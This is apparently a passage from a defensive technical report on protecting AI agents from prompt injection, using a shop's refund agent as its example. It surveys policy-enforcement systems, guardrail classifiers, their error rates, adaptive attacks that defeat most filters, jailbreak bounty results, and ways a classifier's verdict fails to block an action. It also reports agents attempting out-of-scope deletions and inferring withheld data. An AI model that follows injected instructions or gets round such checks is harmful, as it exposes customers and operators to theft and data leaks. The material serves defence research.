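    refuse if amount > order.paid - order.refunded
    refuse if refunded_today(customer) + amount > 200

    add amount to the order's refunds and the customer's total for today
    pay amount to the card that paid for the order

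record every decision, including refusals
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The program looks up everything else, and no argument exists that an email could use to redirect the money to another card. The table below shows how the policy would handle various requests.

| What an email gets the agent to request | Result |
|---|---|
| A $400 refund | Refused, over the limit for one refund |
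| $40 on another customer's order | Refused, wrong owner |
| A second $40 on an order that cost $40 | Refused, nothing left to refund |
| Ten refunds of $100 on the sender's own large orders | Two allowed, eight refused |
| $40 for a kettle that arrived intact | Allowed |
| Refunds to 50 accounts that one attacker controls | Allowed, up to $200 a day for each account |
| A reply containing another customer's address | Not checked, because the policy covers only refunds |

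The shop could limit the damage from the 50 accounts with a second daily cap on refunds across all customers. But an attacker could then use up that cap early in the morning and block legitimate refunds for the rest of the day. It might be sensible to hold further refunds for review once the shop reaches the cap.

The policy also relies on the shop correctly identifying the sender. Anyone can forge the "from" line of an email, so the shop has to verify it or ask customers to log in. Someone who impersonated Maria would gain little from the refund tool, since the money would go to her card, but could gain a lot from a tool that looks up her address.

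The program adds the refund to the totals before it pays, and it must do the check and the addition as a single step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both be checked against a total of $100, and both pass. The policy system in *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also deducts from an allowance before the tool runs, and it does not restore the allowance if the tool fails. A payment that times out may still have gone through, so restoring the allowance could let the agent pay twice. However, an honest customer may have to wait after a genuine failure. For cheaper actions, restoring the allowance is reasonable. The researchers note that Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications, restores a user's message quota when a message fails.

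### Whose permissions the agent uses

The policy above protects the shop only if its rules are complete, so the systems the agent uses should also limit what it can do. The principle of least privilege, which Hardy's compiler also needed, is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. While the agent handles Maria's email, it should be able to access only Maria's orders in the database. If an injected line then leads the agent to request another customer's order, the database rejects the request, even if the developer forgot to write a rule about lookups.

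An agent should have no more permissions than the employee using it, but even the employee's permissions are often too broad. A person who can read thousands of records normally opens one and decides what to copy from it. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent with the same password can read them all and put all the text into the model's input. If an employee can read twenty engineering projects and asks for a summary of one, the backend will accept the agent's request for any of the twenty.

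OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise an application without giving it their password, can narrow this access. The application receives a token that permits only certain kinds of action, and extensions to the standard can tie the token to a particular resource. This works only if the service that issues the tokens has details of the task and every backend enforces the narrower limits. If either condition fails, an enforcement point in front of the backend has to narrow the access instead.

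Credentials should also expire quickly. In a sandbox that Leong built to test enforcement, the software around the model issues a token before the model runs and never shows it to the model. The token allows one kind of action in one folder, works once, and then expires. An attacker who stole it could still use it within those limits, but a stolen database password would give access to every customer's records. The shop could issue a token for each email, valid for a few minutes and only for one customer's orders.

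Permissions are hardest to check when agents call other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe how authority passes from a person to the company that runs the agent, then to the main agent, any agents it calls, and finally the tools. In a well-designed system, authority can shrink at each step but never grow. They also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all these requirements.

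### Three policy systems for agents

A shop with one refund tool can write its policy as ordinary code. A company with hundreds of tools may prefer a policy language, which keeps the rules in one place and lets software check them for errors. Three recent systems differ in the rules they can express and the guarantees they provide.

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Writing a separate policy for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is dangerous because the model that proposes the changes also reads untrusted content.

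Shi and colleagues address the danger by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied, checks whether a proposed policy P′ meets this condition:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. If it does, the change needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the email asks for a summary of recent messages. The agent needs permission to read those messages, which widens the policy. If one of the messages contains an injected request to forward the whole inbox, granting that request would also widen the policy. The solver flags both changes, but a person or another system has to distinguish the legitimate one from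 the attack.

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Progent approved every widening automatically to simulate a careless user. Automatic approval bypasses the guarantee, so the figures show how well GPT-4o wrote policies but are little evidence about the guarantee itself. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes widened a policy, so the extra work was modest, at least on that benchmark.

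*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing rules by hand and because automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver removes the second weakness only if the approver rejects updates that grant permissions the agent shouldn't have. Progent also assumes that the user's initial request is honest. The shop's agent gets only a fixed line and an untrusted email, so a policy drafted from them would be based on little trustworthy information. Progent's fixed, hand-written rules would suit the shop better.

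Agenra adds memory of earlier actions, so its rules can limit how often an agent performs an action, require an address to come from a particular lookup, or require an argument to come from a specific operation. In the paper's main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The text must come from the tool that removes private fields, and the address must match the one in the company directory. If an email convinces the agent to use a different address, the attempt to send the report fails the check.

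The part of Agenra that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs establish, among other things, that no permission exceeds its quota and that each argument has the required origin. They assume that the system processes one call at a time and that developers have described each tool correctly. They do not cover the Python code that passes calls to the Lean program, so that code could still contain mistakes.

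The third system, out-of-band policy enforcement, comes from Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda, a software company that runs its own version in production. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and an agent's developer can only tighten those limits. The system can also change requests and results, for example by adding a condition to a database query before it runs, then removing records or fields from the answer before the model sees them. The researchers prove that, under stated conditions, an agent's own policy can never give it more than the data owner allowed.

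They compared agents with and without the system on simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. Both groups had the same six written rules about handling data. Without the system, protected data reached the model or the answer, or a forbidden action went through, in 57.6% of trials. With it, the rate was 0.2%. Some scenarios had more trials than others, and when each scenario was weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The researchers chose tasks on which the policies would matter, so neither figure is an estimate of the benefit in ordinary use.

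The shop's refund policy gives a practical comparison of the three:

| | Progent | Agenra | Out-of-band enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 limit per refund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the customer's own orders | Yes, if the policy lists the order numbers | Yes, through a designated lookup | Yes, if the system receives each order's owner |
| $200 daily total | No, rules cover only the current call | No, quotas count uses within one task | Not in the released version |
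| Main guarantee | Permissions cannot widen without approval | Quotas and argument origins hold for every call | An agent's policy cannot exceed the data owner's |
| What it depends on | The approver's judgement | Accurate descriptions of the tools | Every call passing through the system |

None of the released versions could enforce the daily total by itself, although doing so takes one line of code in the shop's program. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined total of separate calls among the field's main unsolved problems. Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's production version has such limits, but they publish no tests of them. They also mention Dogwood, a system whose rules can use past events and totals over a period. A developer who needs a daily total should check for that feature or track the total in the refund code.

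A common standard might eventually make such comparisons easier. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. According to the announcement, the standard is meant to extend OWASP's guidance on identity, governance and testing towards enforcement while an agent runs. The announcement lists no requirements, so even when a vendor claims to support the standard, buyers still have to ask which calls its product can refuse.

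### Missing rules and permitted calls

An enforcement point applies only the rules it has, and a developer can easily leave one out. The first version of Agenra's policy for the report let the agent send Alice any public text, because nobody had required the text to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had made under attack, the policy allowed five it should have refused. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. The agent could still run that tool on unrelated text from an attacker and send the result, so they added another rule about the tool's input. The proofs were correct throughout, because they show only that Agenra follows its policy, not that the policy matches what the company wants.

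Removing data from a result does not always keep it secret, either. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the system withheld an email address, but the agent worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual address format and included it in its answer. In another trial, the agent ran searches on a hidden email field, each of which was permitted on its own, and reported how many records matched each one, which revealed part of the field's contents.

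Leong's sandbox had two checks. The first accepted records into the model's input only if they carried a valid signature, and the second allowed a deletion only if a token covered the folder. Across 1,350 trials with three models, the models deleted no files outside a token's scope. In 750 of these trials, the first check rejected a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record before the model ran, so those trials did not test the models' behaviour. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder their token covered, and the second check refused every attempt.

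These refusals follow from the design, as Uppala's 0% did, but Leong's test also checked the implementation. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led through a link to a location outside it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The shop's ownership rule needs similar care, and should use the owner recorded in the order database instead of any name or order details in the email.

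Leong also tested a confused deputy attack. A legitimate tool signed a record containing an attacker's request, and the agent already had a valid token for the folder named in the request. The agent deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials. The signature was genuine and the token covered the deletion, so both checks worked correctly, but the attack still succeeded. The false claim for a $40 kettle works the same way. In both cases the policy limits the loss to what it permits, which is a reason to permit only what the work requires.

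### The costs of writing and enforcing policies

Someone has to write the policies, and there is little evidence on how hard that is. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues say they have not studied how easily developers can use Agenra. Against the attacks they tried, Agenra did no better than a simple guard they wrote by hand. A Qwen model sent a private report in 15 of 20 attacked runs without a guard, and in none with either Agenra or the handwritten guard. So ordinary code may be enough for a small application.

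A policy that filters results also needs a description of the data each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234, about one in eight, declared the structure of their output. For the rest, a developer would have to write the description and keep it accurate as the tool changed.

Policy changes can break legitimate work in unexpected ways, even when they appear to loosen the policy. Suppose an agent may send one message to the warehouse and one to Maria, under two separate permissions that Agenra tries in that order. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either recipient. If the agent writes to Maria first, Agenra counts the message against the first permission, and the agent can no longer write to the warehouse. It can instead write to Maria a second time, which the developer never intended.

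Before a policy change takes effect, a tool in Agenra checks whether the change would break any existing task. In a test on 51 changes, it approved all 21 that broke no tasks and none of the 30 that did. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the result does not show how often the tool would approve a harmless change in practice. An approved change can still be unsafe, because the new policy may keep every existing task working while also allowing harmful new ones.

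Strict enforcement also blocks some of the work users ask for. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since the policies prohibited ten of the 71 tasks outright. Many of the tasks completed without enforcement had also involved a security failure. The share of tasks completed without a failure or a leak rose from 22.0% to 58.9% under enforcement. On the five tasks that the policy should have passed unchanged, the completion rate was 90.0%, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the system would obstruct ordinary work.

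Leong gives an extreme example from a separate test, in which a policy that judged requests by their source reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero. The policy also blocked every legitimate request for a sensitive action that came from a user or a tool, so a support agent under it would be unable to issue refunds.

The shop's policy would sometimes refuse honest customers too. If Maria wrote from her work email address, the ownership rule would reject her refund because the address would not match her account. The agent could then ask her to write again from the address she used for the order, which would take her a few minutes. The shop can find such cases in its record of refusals and decide whether to let customers link a second address.

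## How guardrail classifiers decide and how often they err

The shop's refund policy checks the order, the amount and the sender against the shop's records, but it does not examine the wording of the email. A guardrail classifier examines the text itself, so it can flag a suspicious email that breaks no exact rule. It can also miss an attack or flag an honest customer's email. How often it makes these errors depends on the classifier, the texts it receives and how hard the attacker tries.

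### From a text to a verdict

A developer first chooses which text the classifier inspects. The shop could check each email before it enters the model's input, each reply before it leaves, or each tool call together with the conversation that led to it. The choice limits what the classifier can detect, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be harmful as the answer to a particular request. Some classifiers also can't process every kind of text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that two of Meta's classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, have no way to represent the descriptions of an agent's tools, so Fomin could not test them on attacks that arrive in tool results.

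The software then fits the text to the classifier's input length, which is often far shorter than the main model's. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives input lengths of 512 tokens for PromptGuard 2 and 400,000 for GPT-5.1. If an email is too long, the software either drops the rest or splits the email into windows, scores each one separately and combines the scores, for example by keeping the highest. Nothing checks the dropped text, and an instruction spread over several windows may not look suspicious in any of them. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely for long harmless emails, because any window can trigger one.

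Next, the classifier scores the text. Developers mostly use three kinds:

- A small fine-tuned detector is a language model that its developer has trained further on labelled attacks and harmless texts. One version of PromptGuard 2 has only 86 million parameters, so it runs quickly and cheaply.
- An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with a prompt that asks whether a text is an attack. It needs no training, but it usually answers yes or no, which leaves the developer no score to adjust.
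- A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. It costs almost nothing to run if the main model has already computed them. A company that rents its model over the internet normally can't get at the activations, although it could run a smaller open model alongside and probe that one.

The simplest probe computes its score p as follows:

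p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The software flags the text if the score p is at or above a threshold the developer chose. If w · h + b is 2 for Maria's email, its score is 0.88, so the software would flag it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

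Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. When Fomin raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 for one probe, the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless texts instead of 6.8%, and 53.1% of indirect injections instead of 66.7%. The score also depends on the training data, in which almost half the texts were attacks, so an email in the shop's mailbox with a score of 0.88 has much less than an 88% chance of being an attack.

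### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The probability that a flagged item is an attack depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 emails, of which 10 are attacks, and its classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 attacks, along with about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless emails. Only about 0.9% of the roughly 1,009 flagged emails are attacks.

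In general, if a fraction a of all emails are attacks, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Catching the tenth attack would hardly change this share. For half of the alerts to be real, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless emails. Classifiers for rare events therefore need extremely low false positive rates, and a rate that sounds good in a product description may be far too high.

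The classifier in this example is still informative. A flagged email is about 90 times as likely to be an attack as an average one, and an unflagged email is about a tenth as likely. But if an employee spent three minutes on each alert, the shop would pay for about 50 hours of work to find nine attacks. If the software instead rejected flagged emails automatically, about 1,000 honest customers would get no answer.

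### When two filters miss the same attack

The shop could add a second classifier. Suppose each one misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% (10% × 10%) only if their errors are independent, meaning the second also misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For two classifiers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation r between their misses, the probability that both miss an attack is:

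m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each classifier's miss rate, m, is 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of attacks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second classifier also adds false alarms. If either one can flag an email and each flags 1% of harmless emails, together they flag between 1% and 2%.

Two detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes, so combining different kinds should help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found some evidence for this at Anthropic. They ran a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model. The two fine-tuned classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more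 attacks than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers measured how closely the scores agreed, not whether the detectors missed the same attacks, and they chose the best weights for each combination on the same data they used for testing. However, equal weights worked almost as well, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the benefit.

The assumption that two classifiers err independently also fails when an attacker can retry. Someone who keeps rewording an email until it passes both is searching for texts that both miss.

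### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Developers usually measure error rates on test examples from the same sources as their training examples. Fomin, of the security vendor Zenity, shows how much this can overstate a classifier's performance. He collected about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, 47% of them attacks, and trained probes on the activations of four open models. He first used five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, trains on four fifths of the texts and tests on the remaining fifth, using a different fifth each time. Then he held out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on that one. The second method is closer to the shop's situation, because its customers' emails come from none of these datasets.

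He compared the results using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets, so the share of pairs in which the harmless text scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

One of the datasets consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two tests used different samples, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. In a mailbox of 100,000 such emails, these rates would mean about 800 and 17,400 false alarms, respectively.

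Performance on a particular attack was also hard to predict. In tests on held-out datasets, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of one set of injections in tool results, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of them.

The drop probably occurs because the probes learn to recognise where a text comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a probe can label an Enron email correctly from its layout without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify a text's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. He does not claim to have proved this explanation, because removing 14 features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the results. He also tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

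Fomin also tested existing detectors without retraining them, including two small ones from Protect AI and Deepset, and used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge with four prompts. The table shows some of the rates he measured and what they would mean for the shop's 100,000 emails, 10 of which are attacks.

| Classifier | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
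|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 8% | 4.2% | about 1 | 4,200 | 0.02% |
| Deepset | over 99.9% | 82.4% | 10 | 82,400 | 0.01% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | about 4 | 400 | 0.9% |
| Judge, plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% | about 1 | 1,400 | 0.08% |
| Judge, with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | about 5 | 3,500 | 0.1% |
| Judge, in the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | about 9 | 18,900 | 0.05% |

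Deepset's detector would catch every attack in this mailbox, but an email it flagged would be hardly more likely to be an attack than one picked at random. Protect AI's detector is far more selective. It misses most indirect injections, although it flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. A buyer who knew only one of these figures could easily misjudge the product.

The four judges were the same model with different prompts, and their detection rates ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with the highest rate also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which makes it useless for filtering a mailbox. A published result for "an LLM judge" is therefore weak evidence of how a judge with another prompt would perform.

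These figures are rough guides. Fomin tested the judges on about 10,000 texts and the other detectors on his full collection, so the rows are not strictly comparable. To run the Protect AI and Deepset detectors, he had to convert conversations into plain text, which may have affected their scores. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. None of the harmless texts came from a shop's mailbox, so a developer would have to measure the false positive rate on the shop's own emails.

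### Attackers who revise their attempts

Holding out datasets tests a classifier on unfamiliar attacks, but those attacks do not change in response to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and Nasr and colleagues published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose 12 defences of four types:

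- Three defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a passage that an optimisation program has tuned to block known attacks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe.
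- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tests whether a text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time on an unrelated task and flags any tool call that it makes both times.

All the attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked and revised the best, but they differed in how they produced new texts. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. Search methods have a language model write variations on the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth method relied on human ingenuity, through an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

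The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they expected to work best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in a standard test but 96% of the time with the researchers' methods. Circuit Breakers failed every time. MELON failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

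The table gives the results for the four filters with two of the models they protected. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo, the injection benchmark also used in the Progent tests. An adaptive attack counted as a success if the search found a working text within 800 attempts.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
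|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show why fixed tests had made weak defences look strong. The standard attack never worked on this model, even with no filter at all. Any filter would have scored a perfect 0% on that test, including one that did nothing. Against the adaptive attack, PromptGuard made no difference, with a success rate of 75% both with and without it. (Protect AI's 81% is not directly comparable, because the researchers had to leave out some tasks for that filter.)

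Fixed tests also use attacks that are already public, so developers can train a defence on them or tune it until it blocks them. Blocking these attacks is weak evidence that the defence will stop a new one written with that defence in mind. Some of the original papers did use automated attacks, but these were general-purpose programs that had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

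PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The filters also raised the number of attempts in the median successful search, from 13 against unprotected Gemini to 21 against PromptGuard and 46 against PIGuard. The extra attempts might deter someone writing emails by hand, but they would hardly delay a program.

Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary workplace messages and did not openly tell the model to disregard the user's request. A filter could catch them only by also flagging many honest messages. The shop would have the same difficulty, because an attacker's email can ask for a refund in the same words as Maria's.

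People did even better than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. But most individual submissions failed. Against agents protected by PromptGuard, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the model. The contestants did not know whether a defence was in place, so their success came more from persistence and the number of people trying than from knowledge of the filter.

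The search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage the shop's attackers would lack. The researchers also assumed ample computing power, as is usual in security research, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed against a particular shop. The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several filters did not stop adaptive attacks.

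Revising an attack also helps against newer models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark in which attacking models revise their texts over 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. The defending models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds. The overall rates for Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%) were similar, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness in the scenario a developer cares about.

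### Constitutional Classifiers and narrow topics

Classifiers perform best on a more limited task. Anthropic uses them to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer nearly all questions on a topic and so could let a non-expert use its help to get through a long technical process.

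In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they called a constitution. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. A language model generated example questions and answers for each topic, and the researchers then had these translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreak methods. They trained one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The answer classifier gives a score after every token, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

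The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team trained another version. In automated tests, that version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

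Cunningham and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the first design. Because it checked questions and answers separately, attackers could link the two in ways neither classifier could detect. The new design scores the answer together with the question. To save money, a probe first scores all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier, and the software combines the two scores. The researchers compared four versions, the last of which is the production system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

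| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost relative to first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
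| Probe first, fine-tuned classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so its false positive rate can hardly be higher than that. If a classifier for the shop had the same false positive rate and caught 9 of the 10 attacks, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and 15% of its alerts would be for real attacks.

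The improvements are less certain than they appear in the table. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the first design. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but the researchers' updated version of that system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The results are still much stronger evidence than a low score on a fixed test, because they come from thousands of hours of work by people who could adapt their attacks and had money to gain.

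This success does not carry over to prompt injection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognise the content. But a request to send a file to a certain address may be legitimate from a manager and an attack from a stranger, even if the wording is identical. Honest questions about weapons production are also rare in ordinary traffic, while nearly every email to the shop asks the agent to do something.

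A weapons jailbreak also has to produce a lot of accurate detail, and disguising a request tends to make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An injection needs only one short tool call, such as a $100 refund, so there is much less to disguise or get wrong. The shop also loses money the first time an injection works, whereas the bounty programmes counted an attack as a serious failure only if it worked on most of their questions.

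During tests of the first prototype, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

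## Detection without the power to block

The extra tokens in Anthropic's test came from a fault in the code that should have stopped each flagged answer, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented them. That code is the denial mechanism, which blocks an action judged unsafe before it takes effect.

An application can have a good classifier and no working way to block the actions an attack triggers. Testing the classifier's accuracy will not reveal this gap, because the test checks only its verdicts. Suppose an attacker's email leads the shop's agent to request a $90 refund for a kettle that arrived intact. The refund policy allows it, because the order is real and the amount is under $100. The classifier correctly scores the email as an attack, but the shop still loses the $90 unless the code uses that score to stop the refund.

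### How a correct verdict comes to nothing

The code may only record the verdict. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, developers set each guardrail control to either block or annotate. Microsoft says that for some optional filters, annotate mode returns information about flagged content without filtering it. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, developers needed the company's approval to use annotate-only filtering or to switch the filters off entirely. If the shop used only annotations, it would still pay the $90, but it would have a log entry identifying the attack.

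The log entry still has some value, because the victim of an attack may notice nothing. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In one set of tests, the agent also completed the user's own task in 48.1% of successful attacks, averaged across six agents, so the user would have had no obvious reason to look further.

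A verdict can also arrive too late. Azure's Asynchronous Filter sends text to the reader while the check is still running. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops. A customer's address takes up fewer than 100 characters, so a reader could see all of it before then. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, might not cover text flagged late as copyrighted. Such modes are attractive because they reduce delay. In its code examples, OpenAI labels streaming during the checks "fast" and validating everything first "slow".

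The delay matters more when an agent has tools. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check triggers. Suppose the shop's classifier takes 0.8 seconds, the model requests the refund after 0.5 seconds, and the payment takes 0.2 seconds. The refund is paid 0.1 seconds before the classifier finishes. A faster classifier would usually finish first, but the developer can change one setting to make the agent always wait for the check.

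Some developers pass the detector's verdict to the model as advice, such as by adding a warning that an email looks suspicious. The model can still make the tool call. Ning and colleagues tested a more general warning, telling agents in the system prompt that skills might contain malicious instructions. On a set of the most effective attacks, nearly all the agents still failed more than 70% of the time. A warning about a specific email might work better, but it would still be text in the same sequence as the attack.

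Checks can also fail to run. When this happens, OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from the Agents SDK, continues by default and reports that the check found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example and calls the default "fail-safe", but in security terms it fails open. If a provider retired the model behind the shop's classifier, every email would pass and the agent would appear to work normally. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

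Such failures are not always rare. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran an 80-run experiment in which a model judged an agent's actions, and the judge's errors left 12 runs without a valid result. If a check fails open, an attacker who can provoke an error doesn't need to fool the classifier. A developer can also make a check fail open by accident. One code example in OpenAI's *Guardrails* treats a missing verdict as "not triggered".

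Finally, the classifier may check the wrong text. In the Agents SDK, input checks cover only what the first agent receives from the user, and output checks cover only the last agent's final answer. The shop's agent might finish with "The refund is complete", so the output check would run on a harmless message after the payment had been made. OpenAI's Guardrails library checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, but it checks for personal data only in the agent's input and output. An email that the agent sent through a tool could therefore contain another customer's address and never be checked for personal data.

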